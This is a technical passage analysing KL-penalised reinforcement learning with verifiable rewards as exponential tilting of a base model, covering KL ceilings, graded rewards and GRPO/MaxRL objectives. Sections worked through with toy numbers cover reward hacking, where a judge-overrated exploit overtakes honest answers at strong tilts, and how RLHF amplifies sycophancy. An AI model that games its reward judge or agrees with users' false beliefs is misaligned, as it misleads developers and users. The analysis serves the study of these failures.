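For a hard prompt, most of the KL divergence accumulates in the same narrow window. Developers usually set β, and on that scale the change can look abrupt. If p = 10^−6, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises λ from 10 to 20. The target pass rate then jumps from 2% to 99.8%, and the divergence of the exact optimum rises from 0.19 to 13.77 nats. A sweep over β with only these two values would make the transition look sudden, although the log-odds rise at a constant rate in λ throughout.

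A training set contains prompts of many difficulties, and the average of their logistic curves looks like a staircase with rounded steps. Here is the average for a set in which the four values of p are equally common:

| λ | Average pass rate | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 2.40 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| 14 | 0.89 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 5.92 |
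| Limit | 1 | 5.93 |

From λ = 9 to λ = 11 the average pass rate rises by only 0.04, because the prompts with p = 0.001 already pass most of the time and those with p = 10^−6 still rarely pass. From λ = 13 to λ = 15 it rises by 0.12. The steps for p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 merge because their centres are closer together than the width of a step. If the difficulties are spread continuously, all the steps merge into a ramp, and the average pass rate at a given λ is roughly the share of prompts with p above e^(−λ). A plateau in the exact curve therefore indicates a gap in the difficulty of the prompts, not a limit to what tilting can improve.

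### Averages and very hard prompts

The average ceiling in this example is 5.93 nats, and the prompts with p = 10^−6 supply 58% of it but 29% of the total gain in pass rate. The imbalance gets worse as p falls, because the gain on a prompt can't exceed 1 while its ceiling has no limit. If 1% of a dataset's prompts had p = 10^−100, they would add 2.30 nats to the average ceiling, as much as if every prompt had p = 0.1.

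Such a prompt would make no difference to the actual divergence at any realistic λ. Even at λ = 200, the strength implied by the *Tulu 3* recipe, its target pass rate is less than one in a trillion and its KL divergence is practically zero. Its ceiling is also impossible to measure by sampling, because a prompt with no passes in a thousand attempts might have p = 10^−4 or p = 10^−40, which give ceilings of 9 and 92 nats. An average ceiling over a dataset with many unsolved prompts is therefore mostly guesswork.

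There is a more useful limit, which depends on λ and doesn't require an estimate of such tiny probabilities. The tilted policy maximises μ − KL/λ, so it must score at least as well as the base model, which scores p. Rearranging gives

KL ≤ λ(μ − p).

This bound holds on every prompt, so it also holds on average. At λ = 10 in the table, the bound is 5.9 nats and the actual average divergence is 2.40 nats. A run with a fixed reference model whose average divergence exceeds the bound cannot have reached the exact optimum for its β.

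### When the base model never passes

As the last section noted, tilting does nothing when p = 0, even though the ceiling log(1/p) grows without limit as p approaches 0. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) treats p = 0 and p = 1 as separate boundary cases and proves that the policy does not move in either case.

The two facts are compatible because the ceiling is the limit as λ grows with p fixed. If we instead hold λ at 10 and let p shrink, the divergence goes smoothly to zero: it is 6.43 nats at p = 0.001, 0.19 at 10^−6 and 0.0002 at 10^−9.

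A standard language model gives some probability to every token, so an exactly zero chance of passing needs a special cause. The test suite might be broken and reject everything, the shortest acceptable answer might exceed the length limit, or the sampler might exclude unlikely tokens. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that a KL penalty in this direction caps performance by confining training to the base model's support (the responses it gives positive probability). The penalty does confine training this way, because any probability outside the support makes the divergence infinite, but a standard model's support includes almost everything it could write. At the exact optimum, favoring a solution with a base probability of one in a million adds at most 13.8 nats of divergence, which the reward gain far outweighs at λ = 200. If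 a trained model still never finds the solution, the more likely reason is that training never sampled it.

### Movement that the pass rate did not require

For a policy π that isn't an exact tilt, KL(π ‖ base) also includes the two terms for changes within the passing and failing groups. These terms add up to KL(π ‖ tilted), where "tilted" is the exact tilt with the same pass rate μ as π. The proof uses the log-ratio log(tilted(y)/base(y)), which equals λ × reward − log Z and so depends only on the verdict. Its average is therefore the same under π as under the tilted policy, where it equals the coin-flip KL. Subtracting this average from KL(π ‖ base) leaves the average of log(π(y)/tilted(y)) under π, which is KL(π ‖ tilted). Any measured KL above the coin-flip value is therefore movement beyond what was needed to reach π's pass rate.

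Dymetman ran a toy experiment that produces such movement. His sequences had three tokens, and the verifier passed those whose first and last tokens matched. The policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. The base model passed about 35% of the time, which puts the ceiling at 1.05 nats. At λ = 100, the optimised policy produced the same sequence 99.6% of the time. From his figures, the base model gave that sequence a probability of at most about 0.18, so the policy had moved at least 1.7 nats, including at least 0.6 nats of drift among passing responses.

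Gao and colleagues found the same issue with reward models, where reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement. They observed that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the score. They concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods. With a pass/fail reward, all the unrelated change falls in the within-group terms of the split.

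The ideal comparison for RLVR would subtract the coin-flip value from the KL divergence of whole responses, prompt by prompt. Reports of RLVR runs rarely include the numbers needed. This may be partly because estimating the divergence between two policies usually takes compute-intensive sampling, as *Beyond Normalization* (2026) notes. *PIGEON* (2025), about a vision-language model that learns to find objects, includes a KL curve for a run without a KL penalty. The divergence from the base model rose throughout the 305 training steps, and validation accuracy rose too. Either an exact tilt of growing strength or a policy drifting within the passing group would produce that pattern.

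The most detailed measurements are of individual tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model's next-token probabilities with those of two RLVR-trained versions, at every position in the trained models' responses to AIME problems. The version trained with DAPO, an algorithm used without a KL penalty, had almost the same probabilities as the base model at more than 83% of positions. For the more tightly constrained SimpleRL version, this was true at over 98% of positions. Inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's responses recovered the gain in accuracy.

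An exact tilt predicts this sparsity, but the sparsity isn't enough to confirm one. A response's KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so small differences add up. If 17% of the positions in a 5,000-token response change, an average of 0.01 nats at each of those 850 positions gives 8.5 nats, above the ceiling for p = 0.001. The team counted a position as strongly changed if its Jensen–Shannon divergence was above 0.1. This divergence is symmetric and at most half of KL(π ‖ base), so each such position needs at least 0.2 nats of KL. An exact tilt could therefore average at most 12 strongly changed positions per response for p = 0.1, and 35 for p = 0.001. Counting these positions in each response would test this directly, but the count would have to use full token distributions. The team's main results use distributions with the unlikely tokens cut off.

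A benchmark's overall accuracy gives only a lower limit on the KL that a training run required. DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. If the pass rate on every problem had risen by that amount, from the same starting point, the coin-flip KL would be 0.96 nats per problem. Because this divergence is convex, no other mix of problems with the same averages could require less, but some would require much more. Suppose the base model always solved 15.6% of the problems, and training raised the pass rate on another 62.3% from one in a million to certainty. The averages would be nearly the same, but the required KL would be 8.6 nats per problem. A measured divergence of 5 nats would be mostly drift in the first case and less than an exact tilt requires in the second, so comparing measured and required KL takes the pass rate on each problem.

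Another check doesn't require p. An exact tilt multiplies the probability of every passing response to a prompt by the same factor. Anyone with both models can compute this factor for each response in a batch of passing responses. If it differs between responses to the same prompt, the policy has changed their probabilities relative to each other.

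## What changes when a bounded reward has more than two values?

Many training rewards allow scores between their minimum and maximum. We call these graded rewards. In programming tasks, they usually give partial credit for the tests that a program passes. *RefineRL* (2026), a method for competitive programming, counts the tests passed before the first failure, divides by the total number of tests, and squares the result. A program that passes the first half of the tests and then fails earns 0.25.

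Other rewards give credit for more than passing tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a Python program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, then adds as much as 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. When no test is available, developers often have a language model judge the response against a rubric (a list of criteria). *Chasing the Tail* (2025) lists uses of rubric rewards in science, health and general instruction following.

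Only some results from the last two sections carry over to graded rewards. Responses with equal scores still have the same odds relative to each other as in the base model, but few responses tie when the score is finely graded, so this result constrains the tilted distribution very little.

### Limits for every reward between 0 and 1

One identity gives most of what follows. Let g be any property of a response, such as its length or its correctness. Differentiating the average of g under the tilted policy gives

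d/dλ (average of g) = Cov(g, r),

where the covariance with the reward r is also taken under the tilted policy. If g is the reward itself, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, the value for a fair coin, so a tilt of strength λ raises the average reward by at most λ/4.

The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the base model is λ × (average reward) − log Z. The derivative of log Z is the average reward, so the divergence grows at the rate λ × variance, which is at most λ/4. Integrating from zero gives

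KL ≤ λ²/8.

At λ = 1, a pass/fail reward with p = 0.5 gives 0.111 nats, close to the limit of 0.125. The limit is loose at large λ. When λ is above 8, the bound from the last section (λ times the gain in average reward) is always tighter, because the gain can't exceed 1.

We can now derive the last section's limit on the gain, √(KL/2), which holds for every policy, tilted or not. For any t > 0, no policy can score higher on the objective with tilt strength t than the tilted policy does, so

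t × (average reward under π) ≤ KL(π ‖ base) + log Z(t).

Hoeffding's lemma, which follows from the same variance limit, states that log Z(t) is at most t × (average reward under the base model) + t²/8. Subtracting the base model's average and dividing by t gives a gain of at most KL/t + t/8. This is smallest at t = √(8 × KL), where it becomes

gain ≤ √(KL/2).

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) lists both steps among its standard lemmas. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) objects that most reward models are unbounded, and extends the result to sub-Gaussian rewards. For these rewards, log Z grows no faster than it does for a Gaussian. A reward between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, so the Gaussian limit σ√(2 × KL) becomes √(KL/2).

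### The KL ceiling needs ties at the top

Let q be the base model's probability of getting the top score of 1. The tilt multiplies a response's probability by e^(λr)/Z. Since Z is at least q × e^λ, this factor never exceeds 1/q. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor, so it can't exceed log(1/q). It approaches that ceiling as the tilted policy approaches the base model conditioned on the top score. With pass/fail rewards, q is the pass rate p, so the ceiling is log(1/p).

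With a graded reward, q can be much smaller than the share of good responses. Suppose a judge gives 10 out of 10 to one response in a thousand and at least 8 to half of them. The ceiling is 6.9 nats, compared with 0.69 if the developer counted every score of 8 or more as a pass. A harmful response can become at most 1,000 times as likely under the graded reward, and at most twice as likely under pass/fail.

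If q, the original probability of the maximum score, is zero, the KL divergence from the original distribution has no upper limit. For any score c below the maximum, a strong enough tilt puts almost all the probability on responses that score above c. The KL divergence is then at least about log(1/P(score > c)) nats, where P is the original probability, and this bound grows without limit as c approaches the maximum.

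With a length limit, some response must have the highest score, but if a judge's scores have many decimal places, only one response might reach it. The ceiling is then finite but can be very large, as in the last section's example, where always writing one particular 500-token solution took 150 nats.

### A uniform reward

Suppose the base model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues derive closed forms for this case. The normaliser is Z = (e^λ − 1)/λ, and the average reward is

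e^λ/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ,

which is very close to 1 − 1/λ once λ reaches 5 or so. The KL divergence approaches log λ − 1. The table compares this with a pass/fail reward that has the same average under the base model.

| λ | Uniform: average reward | Uniform: KL (nats) | Pass/fail, p = 0.5: pass rate | Pass/fail: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.04 | 0.731 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.65 | 0.993 | 0.65 |
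| 10 | 0.900 | 1.30 | 0.99995 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.61 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 1.000 | 0.69 |

As λ increases, the average reward levels off in both cases because both rewards have a maximum. The divergence levels off only with the pass/fail reward, where multiple outputs share the maximum. With the uniform reward, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 increases the divergence by 2.30 nats and the average reward by 0.009.

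How quickly this happens depends on how rare scores near the maximum are under the base model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls the tail of a bounded reward heavy if many responses score near the maximum and light if such responses are exponentially rare. Suppose the probability of scoring within x of the maximum is proportional to x^k for small x. For large λ, the average reward is then about k/λ below 1, and the divergence grows like k × log λ. The uniform reward has k = 1. With k = 3, high scores are rarer, and both the shortfall and the growth of the divergence are three times as large.

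Best-of-n gives nearly the same trade-off as exponential tilting for a uniform reward. Its average reward is n/(n + 1) and its divergence is log n − 1 + 1/n, so best-of-10 averages 0.909 at 1.403 nats, while a tilt with λ = 11 reaches the same average at 1.398 nats. Khalaf and colleagues come even closer to the tilt at small divergences by drawing n at random from a Poisson distribution. They argue that assuming a uniform reward loses little generality, because we can replace any continuous score by its percentile rank. This replacement doesn't change the best-of-n policy, which depends only on the ranking, but it does change the tilted policy, which depends on the sizes of the score differences.

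### Partial credit on a test suite

For example, a program can pass none, half or all of a problem's tests, for a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Reward | Base model | λ = 4 | λ = 10 | Limit as λ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.426 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.315 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.259 | 0.939 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.055 | 0.416 | 0.968 | 1 |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.92 | 4.22 | 4.61 |

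As λ increases, the half-correct programs first become more common and then almost disappear. If g is 1 for responses with a particular score and 0 for the rest, the covariance identity implies that their share grows when their score is above the policy's current average and shrinks when it is below. The share of half-correct programs therefore peaks at 32%, when the average reward reaches 0.5 at λ = 4.5. With only two scores, the average always lies between them, so the passing share can only grow.

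Partial credit also lowers the share of fully correct programs at a given λ. At λ = 4, that share is 0.259 in the table, but it would be 0.355 if the reward were 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. With *RefineRL*'s squared reward, it would be 0.323. A fully correct program has weight e^λ in all three cases, but partial credit increases the weight of partly correct programs, which increases Z.

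Partial credit can still help training start, because a group of sampled programs that all fail gives no signal under a pass/fail reward. However, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the fraction of tests passed did not reliably improve final performance over the pass/fail reward, across several base models and algorithms. According to the paper, this is because the fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of progress towards a correct program, and partly correct programs in the same group can push the model's updates in conflicting directions. The exact formula gives a separate reason not to expect a better final policy from partial credit at the same λ.

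Credit for form can have large effects at the tilt strengths that developers use. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the required format earns a bonus of 0.1. At λ = 200, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer being well formatted rather than badly formatted by e^20, or about 485 million. *SecureCodeRL* uses a staged reward that gives 0.6 to a program that prints something but passes no tests. At λ = 10, the tilt multiplies the odds of such a program relative to one with a syntax error by 403, but it multiplies the odds of a fully correct program relative to such a program by only 55.

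A graded reward can also be treated as a set of pass/fail rewards, one for each threshold that the score might exceed. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this view to build a training objective that puts more emphasis on the rarer, higher thresholds, for tasks such as locating objects in images and making code faster. Under an exact tilt, the probability of exceeding any threshold never falls as λ grows, but this is guaranteed only for the score being optimised.

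### How true reward can rise and then fall

With a third score, the true reward on a single prompt can rise and then fall, which the last section ruled out for pass/fail rewards. Suppose a judge gives 0 to ordinary wrong answers, 0.8 to honest correct answers, and 1 to a rare exploit, such as a wrong answer written in a style that the judge overrates. Only the honest answers have value to the developer, so the average true reward is their share of all answers.

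| λ | Wrong (score 0) | Honest (score 0.8) | Exploit (score 1) | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.141 | 0.856 | 0.002 | 0.687 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.007 | 0.799 | 2.28 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.810 | 2.46 |
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.858 | 3.69 |
| 40 | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.749 | 0.950 | 6.91 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.991 | 8.73 |
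| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.21 |

The true reward peaks at 0.990 near λ = 10.5, where the judge's average score reaches 0.8. As λ increases further, that score keeps rising while the true reward falls to zero. The exploit becomes as common as the honest answer at λ = log(999)/0.2, or about 34.5, because e^(0.2λ) then equals 999, the base model's odds of an honest answer against an exploit.

The crossover comes at the logarithm of those odds divided by the difference in score, so making the exploit rarer raises the crossover only slowly. If the exploit were 10,000 times as rare, the crossover would move to about λ = 81. Halving the score difference to 0.1 instead would move it to 69. If the developer capped all scores at 0.8, the two kinds of answer would tie, and the exploit would stay at one in a thousand of the top-scoring responses at every λ. But with a pass/fail cutoff between 0.8 and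 1, only the exploit would pass, so its share would grow with λ.

Tilt strengths above these crossovers occur in practice. The *Tulu 3* recipe implies λ = 200. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) trains image models with a judge's binary verdicts, using β = 0.01 for generation and 0.02 for editing. These correspond to λ = 100 and 50 if the verdicts are worth 0 and 1. With a graded judge at those strengths, the highest-scoring responses would dominate the exact optimum, even if the base model almost never produces them. *Chasing the Tail* similarly argues that performance depends on the proxy reward's accuracy among the highest-scoring responses, not on its average accuracy.

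The divergence hardly changes between λ = 10 and λ = 20, where honest answers have replaced the wrong ones and the exploit is still rare. Graded rewards can produce a plateau like this on a single prompt, whereas pass/fail rewards produce one only when we average over prompts of different difficulty. In this example, the plateau comes just before the true reward collapses.

### How often can the true reward turn?

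Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. It may improve throughout, improve and then decline (which they call reward hacking), decline and then improve, or decline throughout. They look for the turning point, where a further increase in the proxy reward no longer changes the true reward. For an exact tilt, the covariance between the two rewards is zero at this point.

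In their toy example, the proxy x is uniform and the true reward is proportional to x^12 × (1 − x), scaled to a maximum of 1. It peaks at x = 0.92 and falls to zero at x = 1. Their formula gives best-of-n an average true reward of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.27 at n = 100.

Their theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as λ increases is too broad, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the proxy is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 when the proxy is between 0.5 and 0.95 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward rises from 0.45 at λ = 0 to 0.71 at λ = 5, falls to 0.11 at λ = 60, and then climbs towards 1. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with λ. The conclusion holds if the true reward, plotted against the proxy score, has at most one peak or one trough. The judge example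 above and their toy example both meet this condition.

They also tested a single prompt, generating 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and altering the proxy so that it ranked the best summaries in reverse. The true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, as expected from the construction. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which served as the true reward, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Depending on the small reward model, the true reward averaged over the prompts rose and then fell, fell from the start, or improved only at large n. The rise and fall was more pronounced when the preference labels were noisy or fewer. These averages can't confirm the theorem for single prompts, because an average of curves that each turn once can turn several times.

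### When a rare high score reverses the effect

The same mathematics applies to behaviour other than correctness. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. They prove that an exact tilt makes agreement more common if and only if the average of e^(λ × reward) is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. For small λ, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards, but for large λ it depends mostly on the highest rewards in each group.

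The effect on sycophancy can therefore reverse as λ grows. In their example, agreement always scores 1, while a correction usually scores 0 but scores R > 1 with a small probability η. If η × R is below 1, agreement has the higher average reward, so a weak tilt makes the model more sycophantic. A strong tilt makes it less sycophantic because the best corrections outscore every agreeing response. If R = 2, η = 0.1 and the base model agrees half the time, agreement rises to 62.5% at λ = 1.1, returns to 50% at λ = 2.2 and falls to 6% at λ = 5. (Dividing the scores by 2 to fit them between 0 and 1 doubles these values of λ.) The opposite reversal can occur when a few agreeing responses have extremely high rewards.

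Neither reversal can happen with a pass/fail reward. The average of e^(λ × reward) in a group is then 1 + (the group's pass rate) × (e^λ − 1), so the group that passes more often gains at every λ.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops the tilt from increasing agreement. In the example, this penalty is about 0.8 for a very weak tilt, 0.46 at λ = 1.1 and zero from λ = 2.2 onwards. A penalty chosen for one tilt strength can therefore be too small or larger than necessary for another.

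One study measured how often reward models favour agreement, using questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n made sycophancy more common as n grew, and on the others it made sycophancy less common. Comparing average rewards therefore predicted the overall direction in both groups, although this is guaranteed only for weak tilts. The results combine many questions, so they could hide reversals on individual ones.

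## Do training algorithms reach the tilted policy?

The exact formula gives the best policy for one objective, the pass rate minus a KL penalty. Many RLVR algorithms effectively maximise some other function of the pass rate, but this changes only how strongly each prompt is tilted. All of them also move towards their objective by gradient steps, which can take the policy off the tilted curve.

### One curve for every pass-rate objective

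Suppose the objective on a prompt is

F(μ) − β × KL(π ‖ base),

where F is any increasing function of the pass rate μ. We can find the best policy in two steps. First hold μ fixed. F(μ) is then a constant, so the best policy is whichever one with that pass rate is closest to the base model, and that is an exact tilt. Its divergence is the coin-flip KL, which grows at the rate λ as μ increases. Now choose μ. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

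λ = F′(μ)/β.

The optimum is therefore an exact tilt of the base model for every F, and F determines only the tilt's strength. Responses with the same verdict keep their odds relative to one another, and the log(1/p) ceiling still applies. When F(μ) = μ, the derivative of F is 1 and we recover λ = 1/β.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out which function F of the pass rate μ several algorithms maximise. Each algorithm samples a group of responses, gives each one a weight, and adjusts the parameters to raise or lower its log-probability in proportion to that weight. If the weight depends only on the response's own verdict and on how many others in the group passed, the average update is the gradient of some F(μ). REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, uses the verdict as the weight, so its F is μ. Averaging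 over the passing responses alone makes F close to log μ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which standardises the rewards within each group, has an F close to 2 arcsin √μ.

Their analysis has no KL penalty. Adding one with β = 1 gives these optima:

| Objective | F(μ) | λ at the optimum | μ if p = 0.5 | μ if p = 0.1 | μ if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | μ | 1/β | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
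| GRPO | 2 arcsin √μ | 1/(β√(μ(1 − μ))) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Log pass rate | log μ | 1/(βμ) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The log objective puts the most weight on hard prompts, because its slope, 1/μ, is largest when the pass rate μ is low. GRPO's slope is steep when the pass rate is near 0 or near 1. On the prompt with p = 0.5, GRPO's slope stays larger than the penalty's as the pass rate rises toward 1, so the optimum is the filtered model.

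Davis and Recht point out that without a penalty, a sufficiently flexible model always passes at the optimum, whichever F is used. They see no reason to prefer any F to the plain pass rate. With a penalty, the choice of F matters at β = 1, as the table shows, but much less at the values developers use. At β = 0.005, all three objectives have a target of practically 1 on any prompt the base model could solve in a realistic number of attempts.

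They also mention that dividing by the variance of the rewards instead of the standard deviation gives an objective close to the log-odds of passing. The log-odds grow without limit as μ approaches 1, but if a KL penalty is added, the penalty on an exact tilt can't exceed β log(1/p). The best policy is therefore arbitrarily close to the filtered model, however large β is.

### Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning

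*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes the log of the pass rate μ as the proper objective for pass/fail tasks. Its argument uses the example of a maths problem, where the model writes a chain of reasoning and a parser extracts the final answer. The pass rate is the probability of the correct answer, summed over every chain of reasoning that leads to it, so log μ is the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Ordinary supervised training of a classifier maximises the same quantity.

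Davis and Recht doubt this interpretation, arguing that the log objective is a natural maximum likelihood objective only if a prompt has a single correct answer. A maths problem with one final number meets that condition, but a programming problem does so only if we treat all passing programs as one answer. Both papers derive the same objective, so the disagreement is about why one would choose the logarithm.

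The gradient of log μ is the gradient of μ divided by μ, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets 100 times the weight that the plain objective gives it. Sampling makes this hard to achieve exactly. The paper therefore expands the logarithm as a series,

log μ = −[(1 − μ) + (1 − μ)²/2 + (1 − μ)³/3 + …],

in which (1 − μ)^k is the probability that k independent responses all fail. Keeping only the first term gives the plain objective, apart from a constant. Keeping T terms gives

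F′(μ) = (1 − (1 − μ)^T)/μ,

which approaches 1/μ as T grows but never exceeds T. With a KL penalty, the tilt strength can't exceed T/β.

The algorithm, MaxRL, needs only a small change to REINFORCE. Given N sampled responses of which K pass, REINFORCE sums the log-probability gradients of the passing responses and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K and skips the prompt if K is zero. The paper proves that the average of this estimate is exactly the gradient of the series cut off at T = N. More samples reduce the noise in both algorithms' estimates, but only in MaxRL do they also change the objective, bringing it closer to log μ. The version used in practice subtracts the group's average reward to reduce noise, which changes T to N − 1. A later paper, *RL2ML* (2026), builds further objectives that keep this exact match between the finite-sample estimate and the function that training maximises.

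For p = 0.001 and β = 1, cutting the series off at 16 terms barely lowers the target, from 0.184 to 0.178. But at the start of training almost no group of 16 would contain a pass, so most groups would provide no gradient. An objective can therefore weight hard prompts heavily and still produce little training signal from them.

### GRPO's recursion and its fixed point

Mroueh analyses GRPO with a KL penalty directly. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the current pass rate is μ, the average is μ and the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), so the standardised rewards, called advantages, are

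√((1 − μ)/μ) for a pass and −√(μ/(1 − μ)) for a fail.

When the pass rate μ is 0.1, a pass receives 3 and a fail receives −0.33. When μ is 0.9, a pass receives 0.33 and a fail receives −3. The algorithm therefore gives large rewards for rare passes on hard prompts and large penalties for rare fails on easy ones.

Tilting depends only on the difference between the two standardised rewards, which is 1/√(μ(1 − μ)). This difference is at least 2, so the target tilt strength for GRPO with a pass/fail reward is at least 2/β. With the β of 0.001 in the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, that is at least 2,000 relative to each successive reference model. Standardising also removes the scale of the reward, so a reward of 10 for a pass has the same effect as a reward of 1.

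The advantages depend on the policy that wrote the responses, and that policy changes during training. Mroueh therefore treats training as a sequence of rounds. In each round, he computes the advantages from the previous policy's pass rate and then solves the penalised objective exactly. The solution is an exact tilt of the base model, so its log-odds of passing are

log(μₙ/(1 − μₙ)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(β√(μₙ₋₁(1 − μₙ₋₁))).

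This recursion computes each round's pass rate from the previous round's. The added term is always positive, so every round's pass rate is above p, and so is any fixed point (a pass rate that the recursion leaves unchanged). At a fixed point, the tilt strength equals the one we derived from 2 arcsin √μ, so his analysis agrees with Davis and Recht's.

For p = 0.1 and β = 1, the pass rate goes from 0.10 to 0.76, then 0.53, then 0.45, and stays there. It overshoots because the first round keeps using the large advantage for a pass at μ = 0.1 until it reaches its new optimum, although the advantage should shrink as passes become common. For p = 0.001 and β = 5, Mroueh finds that the recursion doesn't settle. The pass rate jumps from 0.001 to about 0.36, back to 0.0015, and then to 0.15. The corresponding objective has a maximum near 0.009, so the oscillation comes from taking full steps with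 out-of-date advantages, and smaller steps with recomputed advantages would avoid it.

There can also be more than one fixed point. For p = 0.1 and β = 1, there is another very close to 1, and a policy that started with a pass rate above about 0.97 would climb to it instead of falling back to 0.45. Mroueh adds a small constant to the variance, as real implementations do, to keep the recursion well defined at pass rates of 0 and 1. If β is small, almost every prompt has only the fixed point near 1. At β = 0.1, a lower one exists only if p is below about two in a billion.

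The analysis idealises training. It drops clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can gain from changing a response's probability. It uses the exact pass rate instead of an estimate from a group, and it assumes each round reaches the best of all possible distributions for each prompt separately. Mroueh relaxes the last assumption with a bound. If the errors of all rounds, measured as differences in probability, add up to at most δ, the final pass rate is within 2δ of the fixed point. The bound is useful only when the total error is small, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

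He tested the theory on GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and β = 0.1, estimating each pass rate from 50 responses. The average pass rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% over one training epoch. Pass rates barely changed on questions the base model never solved, as the theory predicts. The average distance between the measured pass rates and their predicted fixed points shrank, then levelled off. He attributes the levelling off to statistical and optimisation errors.

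On some questions the pass rate moved up and down, and he compares this to the recursion's oscillations. The comparison is doubtful, because at β = 0.1 the recursion's pass rate rises steadily to 1 on any question with p above two in a billion. Noise or the effect of training on other questions more likely caused the movement. The pass rates also come from held-out questions, while the recursion describes training prompts. The experiment therefore supports the theory's predicted direction of change more than its predicted values.

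### Gradient steps favour the likelier response

Every policy in Mroueh's sequence is an exact tilt because he assumes that each round solves its objective exactly. Gradient training doesn't solve it exactly, and many recipes now omit the penalty that would pull the policy back. According to Dymetman, critics of the penalty consider it unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without it, all policies that always pass score the same, so the final policy depends on the path that training takes.

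The simplest model of that path gives each response y its own adjustable score θ(y) and makes its probability proportional to e^θ(y). The derivative of the pass rate with respect to one score is

π(y) × (verdict − μ).

A small gradient step therefore raises the score of each passing response by an amount proportional to π(y)(1 − μ). Subtracting this rate for two passing responses gives the formula in Li and colleagues, apart from a constant for the number of prompts:

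d/dt log( π(y₁)/π(y₂) ) = (π(y₁) − π(y₂)) × (1 − μ).

The right-hand side is positive whenever y₁ is the more likely response, so the odds in favor of y₁ grow. An exact tilt would add the same amount to both scores and leave the odds unchanged. The two differ because the policy samples the more likely response more often, so training reinforces it more often.

The four-response example from earlier sections shows how large this effect is. The base model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only C and D pass. Under gradient training, e^(−θ) falls at the same rate for C and D, so the difference between the two quantities stays constant, and we can solve for the whole training path.

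| Pass rate | Odds of C to D, exact tilt | Odds of C to D, gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (base model) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | about 40 |

In the limit, the policy always answers C. It drifts slowly near the end because of the factor 1 − μ. At a pass rate of 0.99, it still answers D 2.4% of the time, whereas the filtered model would do so 33% of the time.

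Changing the objective from μ to some other F(μ) doesn't help on a single prompt. It multiplies every component of the gradient by F′(μ), which changes how fast the policy moves along its path but not the path. In this model, REINFORCE, GRPO and MaxRL without a penalty all give the same odds of C to D at a given pass rate.

The choice of sampler does matter. MaxRL's ideal update averages the gradient of log π(y) over passing responses from the current policy, so a response that gains probability early is sampled more often and can gain still more. If the passing responses came from the fixed base model instead, following the same average would minimise KL(filtered ‖ π), and a flexible policy would end at the filtered model, with D at 33%.

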